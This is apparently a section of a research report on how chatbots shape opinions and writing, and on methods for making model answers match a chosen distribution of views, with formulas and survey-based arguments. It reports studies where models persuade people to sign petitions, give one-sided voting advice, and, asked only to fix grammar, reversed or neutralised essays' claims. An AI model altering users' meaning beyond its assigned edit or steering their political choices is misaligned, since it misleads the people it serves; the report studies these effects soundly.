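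People don't always act on their opinions, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and told models to persuade them in conversations of about seven minutes. Compared with people who discussed a neutral topic, those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another.

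The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A chatbot might therefore help a party by getting its supporters to vote, even if it changes nobody's mind, and this effect would not show up in a study that measures only opinions.

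Neutral chatbots seem to have less effect on party loyalty. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments in which nearly 2,900 young voters with no party used a chatbot that explained the parties' positions. Their knowledge of the issues they cared about rose by about 13 percentage points, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people who used a nonpartisan AI guide chose candidates who better matched their policy views. People may be more open to advice about candidates than about parties because they know less about the candidates.

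Auditors found that chatbots in the Netherlands named the same two parties to most people who asked for voting advice, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot with that skew. The effect on an election would also depend on how many people ask. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use a chatbot's voting advice in 2025. If they all did, and the advice moved four in every hundred of them to the PVV, the party would gain 0.4% of the vote, or a little over half a seat in the 150-seat parliament.

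### Outside the laboratory

Participants in experiments are usually more attentive than ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to a chatbot and doubt that it would be easy to get the same engagement without payment. Even paid participants sometimes ignore the chatbot. In Aldahoul and colleagues' study, participants sent no message in 391 conversations.

Outside an experiment, people can also check what they read. Salvi and colleagues told participants not to look up the books online, so a bad review elsewhere couldn't counter the chatbot's praise. Checking other sources helps less if they are skewed the same way, or if the chatbot and the shopper rely on the same few websites.

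Suspicion may make people harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less after they were warned that it leaned towards one party. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. That knowledge may have made them more resistant than ordinary users, who expect neutral help, so laboratory experiments may sometimes understate the effect.

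Users also ask leading questions, which can make a chatbot follow their views instead of changing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for progressive sources and strategic voting advice because she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude told her to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman. She had already decided to oppose Pratt, but she left the choice between two of his opponents to Claude.

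Fears about misinformation have less support. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in 2024. In its trials with 2,858 people, chatbots improved political knowledge roughly as much as web search did, even when prompted to be more persuasive. But an accurate answer can favour one party by leaving the others out.

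Repeated use could make the real-world effect larger. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the influence of one conversation to fade, but people return to the same chatbot week after week, and each conversation could renew a small influence. These experiments tested one or two sessions, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Better stories, less variety

Writers have good reason to accept a model's help even if it makes writing less varied overall. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without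 GPT-4's ideas, and the least creative writers gained the most.

The stories also became more alike, by about 9% to 11% of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI. That is a modest change, and the experiment covered only very short stories.

How people use the model affects how varied and how good their writing is. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write 1,000-word stories, first alone and then with ChatGPT 3.5, an older model. When the model did all the work and students only approved or rejected it, the stories were less varied than when students developed the ideas and outline themselves. They were also worse than stories that students and the model wrote together throughout.

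Help from a language model can also change what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 100 people in which heavy users of a model were nearly 70% more likely to write a neutral essay on whether money leads to happiness. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more.

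A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had three models revise them, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar, whereas the students' own revisions varied in direction. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Many of the edits made essays more neutral or more positive about the technology, which would suit a company that sells self-driving cars.

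Evidence from real texts is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026. A detector identified 21% of the reviews as AI-written or heavily AI-edited. Those reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Researchers whose reviewers used AI may have had an advantage, but those reviewers might also have given higher scores without it.

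*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made writing simpler and more uniform without changing its core content. Other technologies can have a similar effect. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that software became worse at guessing scientists' first language from their English papers, but most of the decline came before chatbots, around the time machine translation improved in 2016. The further decline after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant.

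Some of the effect may last only while people use the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI access wrote better essays that contained detectable AI text. When they wrote without AI in the next session, the detectable AI text disappeared.

### Could the skew feed on itself?

If people publish what language models write, and developers train new models on that text, a favoured product or phrase could become more common with each generation of models. Researchers have observed parts of this loop, but the evidence that it increases skew still comes mainly from theoretical models and simulations.

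In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimated that 24% of pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. Pages open to automated collection are a main source of training data. But the share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer that favours widely linked sites would collect less AI text.

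A simple calculation shows how the loop might work. Let h be a product's share of mentions in text by people, and a the fraction of training text that models wrote. If a model trained on text where the product has share s recommends it with share m(s), the product's share in the next round of training text is

$$s' = (1-a)\,h + a\,m(s)$$

Suppose a product gets 60% of the mentions in text written by people, models write 24% of all text, and each model sharpens the odds enough to turn a 60/40 split into 88/12. The product's share of all mentions then rises to 67%, and the next model trained on that text recommends it 97% of the time. If the product's share in people's own writing stays at 60%, it levels off at about 69% of all mentions and 98% of recommendations. But if people buy the product on the model's advice and then write about it, its share in their writing rises too, and both figures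 level off higher.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to beliefs. In its mathematical model, a community with feedback loops and moderate mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief. The paper also reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity in real GPT usage data after new versions came out, and presents this as the first real-world evidence of a loop. But a new version could cause these drops directly by giving narrower answers, without any of its text being fed back into training.

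A feedback loop is likely in software tools, because agents write so much code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models favoured established code libraries over newer ones that were growing faster. They also often used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, where the reference solutions did not. If developers train later models on that code, NumPy will appear in the training data more often than it would if humans had written all the code. A library can still lose such an advantage quickly, as Prisma did when Claude Code switched to Drizzle.

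## How closely can a model be made to match a chosen distribution?

Training a model on survey results can bring its multiple-choice answers fairly close to the public's. Changing the mix of views in its written replies to ordinary questions is harder, and few studies have tested whether their methods do so.

These methods need a target distribution, which someone has decided the model's answers should follow. In most studies the target comes from a survey. If 54% of Americans choose an answer, the model should choose it 54% of the time. Distributional alignment is how closely the model's answers match those of the group surveyed.

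### Measuring the match

An early benchmark, which Meister and colleagues published in 2024, scores a model with this formula:

$$D = \frac{1}{|G|\,|Q|}\sum_{g \in G}\sum_{q \in Q} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\,y_{g,q,i} - \hat{y}_{g,q,i}\right|$$

Here y is the share of group g that gives answer i to question q, and ŷ is the model's share for that answer when it is told to answer as that group. The formula averages the total variation distance over questions and groups, so a lower score means a better match.

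Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, includes a Pew Research Center question that asked Americans how much priority the federal government should give to increasing education spending. The table compares their answers with those of an invented model.

| Answer | Survey | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 80% | 26.2 |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 15% | 19.0 |
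| A lower priority | 8.2% | 4% | 4.2 |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% | 2.9 |

The differences add up to 52.3 points, and half of that is a distance of about 0.26. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.38, and one that always chose "a top priority" would score 0.46. Across Meister and colleagues' whole benchmark, which covers political opinions, values in different countries and interest in particular books, those two strategies scored 0.36 and 0.71.

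Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Moving 20% of the answers from "a top priority" to "should not be done" gives a distance of 0.20, the same as moving them to the next option down. Some studies use Wasserstein distance instead, which also counts how far along the scale the answers move, so the first change would give three times the distance of the second. Scores on the two measures can't be compared directly.

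### Why do different readings of one model disagree?

A researcher can read the token probabilities or count repeated answers, as described earlier, or ask the model to state the distribution in words, such as "A: 50%, B: 30%". At a temperature of 1, counting answers from separate requests gives the same result as the token probabilities, apart from random variation. Meister and colleagues instead asked for 30 answers in a single reply. The table shows their results for two models of the time, averaged over all the surveys.

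| How the researchers read the distribution | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities, with adjusted temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

Both models' token probabilities were further from the survey results than equal probabilities for every option would have been. However, both models could write out distributions that were much closer to the results.

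Preference tuning probably explains much of this, because it concentrates the token probabilities on a few answers. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so a large part of that error was overconfidence. The adjustment did little to reduce Llama 3's error, perhaps because Llama 3 often ranked the answers in the wrong order, and changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking.

Asking for 30 answers in one reply helps for the same reason that lists helped with random numbers. The measurement is somewhat noisy, though, because even 30 perfect draws would differ from the true distribution by about 0.115 on average. Stating a distribution requires no draws, only a rough knowledge of what people think.

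Better instructions still leave a gap between the model's distribution and the chosen one. Jang and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o without much success, including one that reported the model's own measured skew, one that named mode collapse and told the model to counteract it, and one that gave 20 example answers in the right proportions.

When someone asks a chatbot a question, it samples an answer from its token probabilities, however well it could have described the distribution of public opinion. Ordinary software could instead draw an answer at random from the distribution the model describes. Meister and colleagues suggest that this might work, but note that existing systems for simulating people don't do it.

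### Matching survey results

The easiest way to improve the match is to correct the model's figures afterwards. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) collected the answers of 15 models to 92 questions from three surveys, on science and health, American public opinion, and values around the world. A model might estimate that 60% of people trust doctors and nurses a lot when the survey's figure is 25%. The paper used such pairs to fit a regression, a statistical formula that predicts the survey's figures from the model's, and then rescaled the corrected figures to add up to 100%.

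On questions from the same surveys that had been left out of the fitting, the correction raised the match by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale based on Wasserstein distance. For the most powerful model in each of five families, the average score for repeated answers rose from about 64 to 85, while the score for stated distributions rose from about 80 to 85. Between one and ten survey results were enough to fit a useful correction. But the correction improved the match for some demographic groups and worsened it for others, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular group.

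Jo changed the model itself, a small one called Llama-3.2 1B, by training it on about 1,050 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where pᵢ is the survey share of answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. This quantity is lowest when the two distributions are identical, so the training has no built-in push towards the most popular answer. On the education question, it aims for 53.8% on "a top priority". If a developer treated the same shares as raters' votes and used ordinary preference tuning at β = 0.1, starting from even odds, that answer would get about 99%.

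Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the target distribution from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. The best single temperature for all questions only reduced it to 0.17. Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every other topic. For example, training on questions about politics improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. The targets were the results for the public as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could match particular groups.

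Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, where 49 of 100 respondents said magazines and 43 said newspapers. On new questions, the total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The training also made the model cut off about one story in three before the end and tell jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" When Jo trained the model on the Pew questions instead, it got worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These side effects might be smaller in a larger model, but Jo tested only this one.

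Both approaches need survey results to learn from. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to do without them by simulating a population:

1. A language model picks the characteristics that matter for the question, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender.
2. Software combines these into groups, using public statistics for the country, and a language model removes implausible combinations.
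3. A language model writes a short profile of a person from each group, then several different perspectives that people in that group might hold.
4. A language model answers the survey question from each perspective, and the software averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested this method on 28,763 country–question pairs from 131 countries. They compared it with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. They measured error with Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like total variation distance, is zero for identical distributions. The new method's error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's, depending on the model and the set of questions. On 1,191 questions set aside for testing, three of four models also had lower error with the new method than with training on survey results. The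 fourth, Mistral-7B, did clearly better with training on survey results (0.217 compared with 0.292).

To check individual groups, Wu and colleagues used individual respondents' records to rebuild survey results for about 79% of their simulated groups. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one cut the error for these groups by 30%, so the improvement in the country averages wasn't just due to errors cancelling out.

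Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is odd for a method meant to represent a population. The researchers found that the estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave those errors more influence. Equal weights may therefore hide a fault in the simulation and might not work as well on other surveys.

### Weighting variety separately

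Soft Preference Learning, the method by Slocum and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. The developers maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;+\; \lambda H(\pi) \;+\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where λ is the weight on entropy and β now controls only the tie to the reference model. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

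$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\; p^{1/\lambda}$$

In ordinary preference tuning, λ equals β. When λ is 1, the exponent on p disappears, and the model's answers follow the raters' shares. The table shows how often the model would give the leading answer if the reference model gave every answer equally often. The last column uses the income inequality survey from the start of the report, in which 55% chose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other measures.

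| λ | Raters split 55/45 | Raters split 55/20/15/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 81% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |

Even at λ = 1, the reference model somewhat influences the tuned model. If the reference model gives the answer with a 55% target only 10% of the time, and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives that answer 49.5% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with β fixed at 0.1 and λ ranging from 0.1 to 1.1. Higher values of λ generally made its replies more varied but eventually made them worse. The model did best at a setting between ordinary tuning and proportional shares. For the same loss of quality, the method gave more variety than raising the sampling temperature did.

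The example stories come from a model with λ set to 0.2, twice the ordinary value. They are clearly more varied than the ordinary model's stories, which kept naming the doctor Amelia. But at that setting the formula still gives the minimum wage 99% of the answers, so a developer could make a model's stories more varied while leaving minority opinions almost as rare as before.

### A guaranteed minimum share

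Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a rule about fairness and look for a training method that satisfies it. Their rule, population-proportional alignment, says that every answer must get at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best:

$$\pi(y_k) \ge c\,w_k \quad \text{for every answer } y_k$$

Here w_k is the share of people whose favourite is answer k, and c is between 0 and 1. If c is 0.8, an answer that 20% of people like best must appear at least 16% of the time. If c is 1, the model's shares must equal the population's.

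Developers can't reach c = 1 in general, because raters usually compare only two answers at a time. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair ties at 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. In a second population where all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair also ties, but B is the favourite of a third of the people. No method that uses only the comparisons can tell these populations apart.

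The comparisons do set an upper limit on each answer's support. People whose favourite is A choose it in every comparison, so A's share of favourites can't exceed its worst result against any other answer. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and set each answer's probability in proportion to it:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

This guarantees a c of at least one divided by the sum of the limits. In both populations above, every limit is 0.5, so each answer gets a third and c is at least 2/3. In the first population, half the people like A best but A gets only a third, while B gets a third although nobody likes it best. With only two answers, the limits add up to one and the match is exact, so a 55/45 split stays 55/45. With many answers, the guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee a c above 2/M for every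 population. For ten answers, that maximum is 0.2.

The method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the raters can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2 of the answers. If a party's supporters are 20% of the raters, for example, they could get it to at most 60% of the answers. Under ordinary tuning, a small change in reported votes can change which option gets nearly all the answers.

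In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the new method gave every film at least 49% of the share it would get if shares were exactly proportional to support. Standard RLHF gave some films no share. However, people would have preferred the new method's recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

The gains were smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers, c was only 0.09, although DPO's was close to zero. They also tested general instructions, using GPT-4.1 to supply the preferences of simulated groups. There, c rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that wanted different writing styles, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups with different levels of expertise. So real training may only partly reach the ideal policy described in the proof.

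### A target that the developer sets

Soft Preference Learning and Kim and colleagues' method both take their target from the raters. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose it. In stance-distribution matching, the developer decides how often each viewpoint should appear and adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,t)$$

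Here v is the model's current mix of viewpoints, t is the target mix and κ is the strength of the new penalty. (The symbols here differ from the paper's, where β is the inverse of this one.) The best policy gives each viewpoint s a share proportional to

$$v_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; t(s)^{\,\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

where v_RLHF is the mix that ordinary tuning would produce. Suppose ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 turns a 55/45 split into 88/12, and the developer wants 55/45. With κ = 0.1, the model settles at 75/25, and with κ = 0.9 at about 59/41. Dierking and colleagues also prove that the penalty changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Among replies that express the same viewpoint, the probabilities keep the proportions that ordinary tuning gives them, so the model can still prefer clear replies to muddled ones.

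The new penalty also keeps the less popular viewpoint from disappearing. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, ordinary tuning pushes that viewpoint towards 0%. In the same example, with κ held at 0.1, it never falls below about 10%.

In training, one judge model decides whether a prompt raises the chosen issue. The model being trained then writes several replies, and another judge places each reply on a scale between the two opposing views. The software compares the combined ratings with the target and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The result depends on the judges. If the second judge rates one-sided replies as neutral, the model would learn to write more of them.

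To save computation, this version combines the ratings from all the relevant prompts. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix is what matters once a model is in use. But a model could reach a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so everyone who asked a particular question would get the same view. The overall mix would offer little protection to a party or supplier that depends on one question.

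The evidence so far is preliminary. In two tests with a Llama 3 model, training rewarded one side of a cultural value, such as individualism, while holding the mix of views on a different value near a target. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second.

### Asking for several answers

Users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can ask it for more than one answer. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with their account of typicality bias, the prompt asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. A request for one joke tends to produce the model's most likely joke. The most likely list of five contains different jokes, so even a model with a narrow distribution gives some variety.

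The table shows the average variety of poems, stories and jokes across the tested models, measured from embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as plain requests do. By the figures in their table, asking for a list without probabilities accounts for 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. People who rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4 gave an average of 1.83 for plain requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

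Asking for a plain list also helps with a broader range of requests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of requests from real chatbot conversations. Its measure adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. The best single model scored 18.5% when each prompt asked for one answer, 19.7% when it asked for two, and 23.8% when it asked for all valid answers.

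Liu and colleagues found that answers became worse and less consistent in quality as a list went on, and that single answers were better on average. For someone who wants only one good answer, asking for one is still better than asking for a list.

In verbalized sampling, the model writes the probabilities as text, so they don't necessarily match how often it would give each answer. They can still be useful for simulation. Zhang and colleagues had models play people asked to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and software chose one. The donations were closer to those of real people than when the model wrote only one reply per turn.

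### Which methods change what users see?

Demographic Pluralism and the correction from Kambhatla and colleagues both estimate what people think. A pollster or a company testing a product could use those estimates, but someone who asks the chatbot for its view gets the same answer as before. Verbalized sampling changes what a user sees if the software shows the whole list of answers. A small supplier that a chatbot would almost never name in a single recommendation might then appear third of five.

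Methods that alter the model can change the answer given to someone who asks only once. Soft Preference Learning, population-proportional alignment and stance-distribution matching alter it during tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some of the network's layers to their base-model state after tuning. This makes other correct answers more likely, and combining it with verbalized sampling worked better than either alone. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use them on most commercial chatbots.

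Even when training changes a model, users may not notice. After training the small Llama model on the Pew surveys, Jo asked it open questions, including about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. The replies were not discernibly different from the original model's. The model had learned to spread its choices over the letters A to D, which was enough to improve its survey score. To show that a method affects conversations, researchers have to measure the views in written replies, as Dierking and colleagues do with their judge model.

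## Should a model's answers match the views of a population?

A developer who could give a model any distribution of answers would still have to choose one. Public opinion is clearly the right target for predicting a survey and the wrong one for answering a chemistry question. The right target is less clear for political questions and personal decisions.

### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims for questions on which people disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model covers every reasonable answer in a single reply. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a stated population do.

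These aims suit different people. A voter who is still deciding may want to see every view, while a novelist may want a speech by a convinced socialist. A pollster testing a questionnaire wants realistic proportions. For each aim, someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt, or which population to match.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that tuned models' answers varied less in wording than base models' answers but were longer and more comprehensive. The study covered only small models and two sets of questions. Still, if each reply lists several views, users can see a range of views even when the model's replies vary little.

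### One question, four ways to answer

Slocum and colleagues imagined a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people support a higher minimum wage, 20% more education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy, meant to stimulate job creation. Suppose a million people whose views divide in the same way put this question to a chatbot. The table shows how many of them would receive each answer under four rules.

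| Rule | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes | Askers who get the answer they favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw in proportion to support | 550,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 37.5% |
| Always give the top answer | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Give each answer equally often | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| List all four | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100%, alongside three others |

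For the rules that give one answer, the last column comes from

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_i s_i\,q_i$$

where sᵢ is the share of askers who favour answer i and qᵢ is the share of replies that give it. A proportional draw makes the two equal, so the sum is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375. No lottery can beat the top answer on this measure, because every reply that switches from the most popular answer to another one is less likely to reach someone who agrees with it.

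### What proportional answers protect

Defenders of proportional answers can accept this arithmetic, because a view can be represented in answers given to people who disagree with it. People who want lower taxes gain little when a chatbot repeats their own view to them, but they do gain when other people hear it. Under a proportional draw, 100,000 people get the answer about lower taxes, including 90,000 who prefer something else, whereas nobody gets it if the chatbot always gives the most common answer.

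The same is true of parliaments. If a party with 55% of the vote took every seat, each seat would match the views of that 55%, compared with an average of 37.5% of voters under proportional representation. Few people would call the one-party parliament more representative.

A proportional draw also gives people no reason to lie about their views. It is equivalent to picking one person at random and giving their favourite answer. Kim and colleagues note that social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Your answer matters only if the draw picks you, and then it decides the outcome, so you do best by naming your real favourite.

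Averaging people's views can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for self-driving cars that represents each person's moral views as a list of weights, averages the lists, and has the car follow the average. If a randomly drawn person decided each disputed case, a 20% minority would get its way in 20% of them on average. Under averaging, by the paper's formulas, the minority gets its way in about 16% if its weights are at right angles to the majority's, and about 6% if the two sets of weights point in nearly opposite directions, 150 degrees apart. If both groups misreport their views to gain an advantage, the majority wins every dispute whenever the process reaches a stable outcome.

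*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a single model can match the average effects of random dictatorship to any desired accuracy, so a developer wouldn't need a separate model for each person. The paper also proves that ordinary RLHF has the same average effects as picking a rater at random for each question. But that proof leaves out the KL penalty, and with it the exponent that turns a 55/45 split into 88/12, so it doesn't describe models tuned in the usual way.

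Someone can support choosing answers by lottery and still reject proportional shares. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a language model as a rule that turns people's preferences into probabilities, and many such rules exist. One of them, the maximal lottery, picks a distribution that no other can beat in majority comparisons, as Kim and colleagues explain. An answer that a majority prefers to each of its rivals gets all the probability, so the minimum wage would get 100%.

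The case for matching is simplest when the goal is to simulate people. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. If 55% of voters support the measure, a model that always gives the most common answer will predict unanimous support. Jo also suggests that model-generated book reviews should match the spread of real readers' opinions, because models tend to write overwhelmingly positive reviews.

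### Is a lottery fairer than a fixed answer?

Philosophers have long defended lotteries for goods that people can't share. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on John Broome's account of fairness. Broome argues that a person who has a claim to a good, for example because of need or merit, still has that claim when someone else's is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney because of a difference of two percentage points.

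Broome's solution is a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. If cᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, that person's chance of winning is

$$P(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery would be very unfair if one claim were far stronger than the other. With survival chances of 99% and 1%, the weaker claimant would still win once in a hundred draws. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend partial lotteries. For example, a decision-maker could give half the places to the people with the strongest claims and fill the other half by lottery from the next-strongest group.

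The argument is stronger when a system is widely used. One employer with an odd hiring rule does limited harm, because the people it rejects can apply elsewhere. If many employers use the same software, the same people may be rejected everywhere. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered the expected quality of the choices by 2% cut the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%.

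Using a lottery also made selection only slightly less accurate on real data. Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records to choose who should get help finding work. Of the quarter of people the software ranked most at risk, about 63% stayed unemployed for at least a year. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

A chatbot that recommends one product is also distributing something scarce. If three accounting programs are equally good, their makers have equal claims to the recommendation, and a model that always names the same program ignores two of those claims. This is a reason to spread recommendations, but not to match public opinion, because the weights in Broome's lottery come from need or merit. Popularity is a plausible weight in politics, where each citizen's view counts equally, but a product's past sales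 are at best a rough measure of its quality.

The argument also has limits. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal trials because each defendant deserves a verdict based on the evidence, not on a comparison with other defendants. Someone who asks a factual question similarly deserves an answer based on the evidence.

### Which population, and which options?

Suppose the 55/20/15/10 split comes from a national survey, but the chatbot's users are younger and divide 30/25/35/10. A model that matches the nation will mention the minimum wage most often, while one that matches its users will mention basic income most often. Matching the world's population might put a different policy first. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that social inequality shapes the views that surveys record, and that those views change over time, so copying them may preserve past exclusions.

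One reply, suggested by Wojtowicz and colleagues' work, is that every tuned model already gives some people's views more weight than others', because the developer chose the raters. A stated target at least lets the public see that choice and argue with it. This is a good reason to publish the target, but not a reason to choose any particular population. For a simulation, the research question usually determines which population to use.

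A model can also match a population's overall views while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, one with 80% support for option A and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

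The list of options also matters. Suppose the pollster replaces the single minimum-wage option with three versions of it, which get 19%, 18% and 18%. The table shows how often a model would then recommend some form of minimum-wage increase.

| Rule | One minimum-wage option | Three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Draw in proportion to support | 55% | 55% |
| Always give the top answer | 100% | 0% |
| Give each answer equally often | 25% | 50% |

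Education, at 20%, is now the most popular option, so a model following the top-answer rule always gives it. Of the three, only the proportional draw is unaffected by a simple split.

Whoever writes a questionnaire controls part of the distribution. Slocum and colleagues' list, for example, includes lower taxes on the wealthy but not higher ones. If the pollster added higher taxes, and that option took 20 points from the minimum wage and five from basic income, the model's share for the minimum wage would fall from 55% to 35%, although nobody had changed their mind. Open-ended surveys would reduce the writer's control, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody has collected data on how often people give each answer.

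Matching a population's answers to each question separately can also produce combinations of views that nobody holds. Suppose half of a population supports both a higher minimum wage and a basic income, and the other half opposes both. A model that supports each policy half the time, independently, will match the population on both questions, but half of its simulated people will support one policy and oppose the other.

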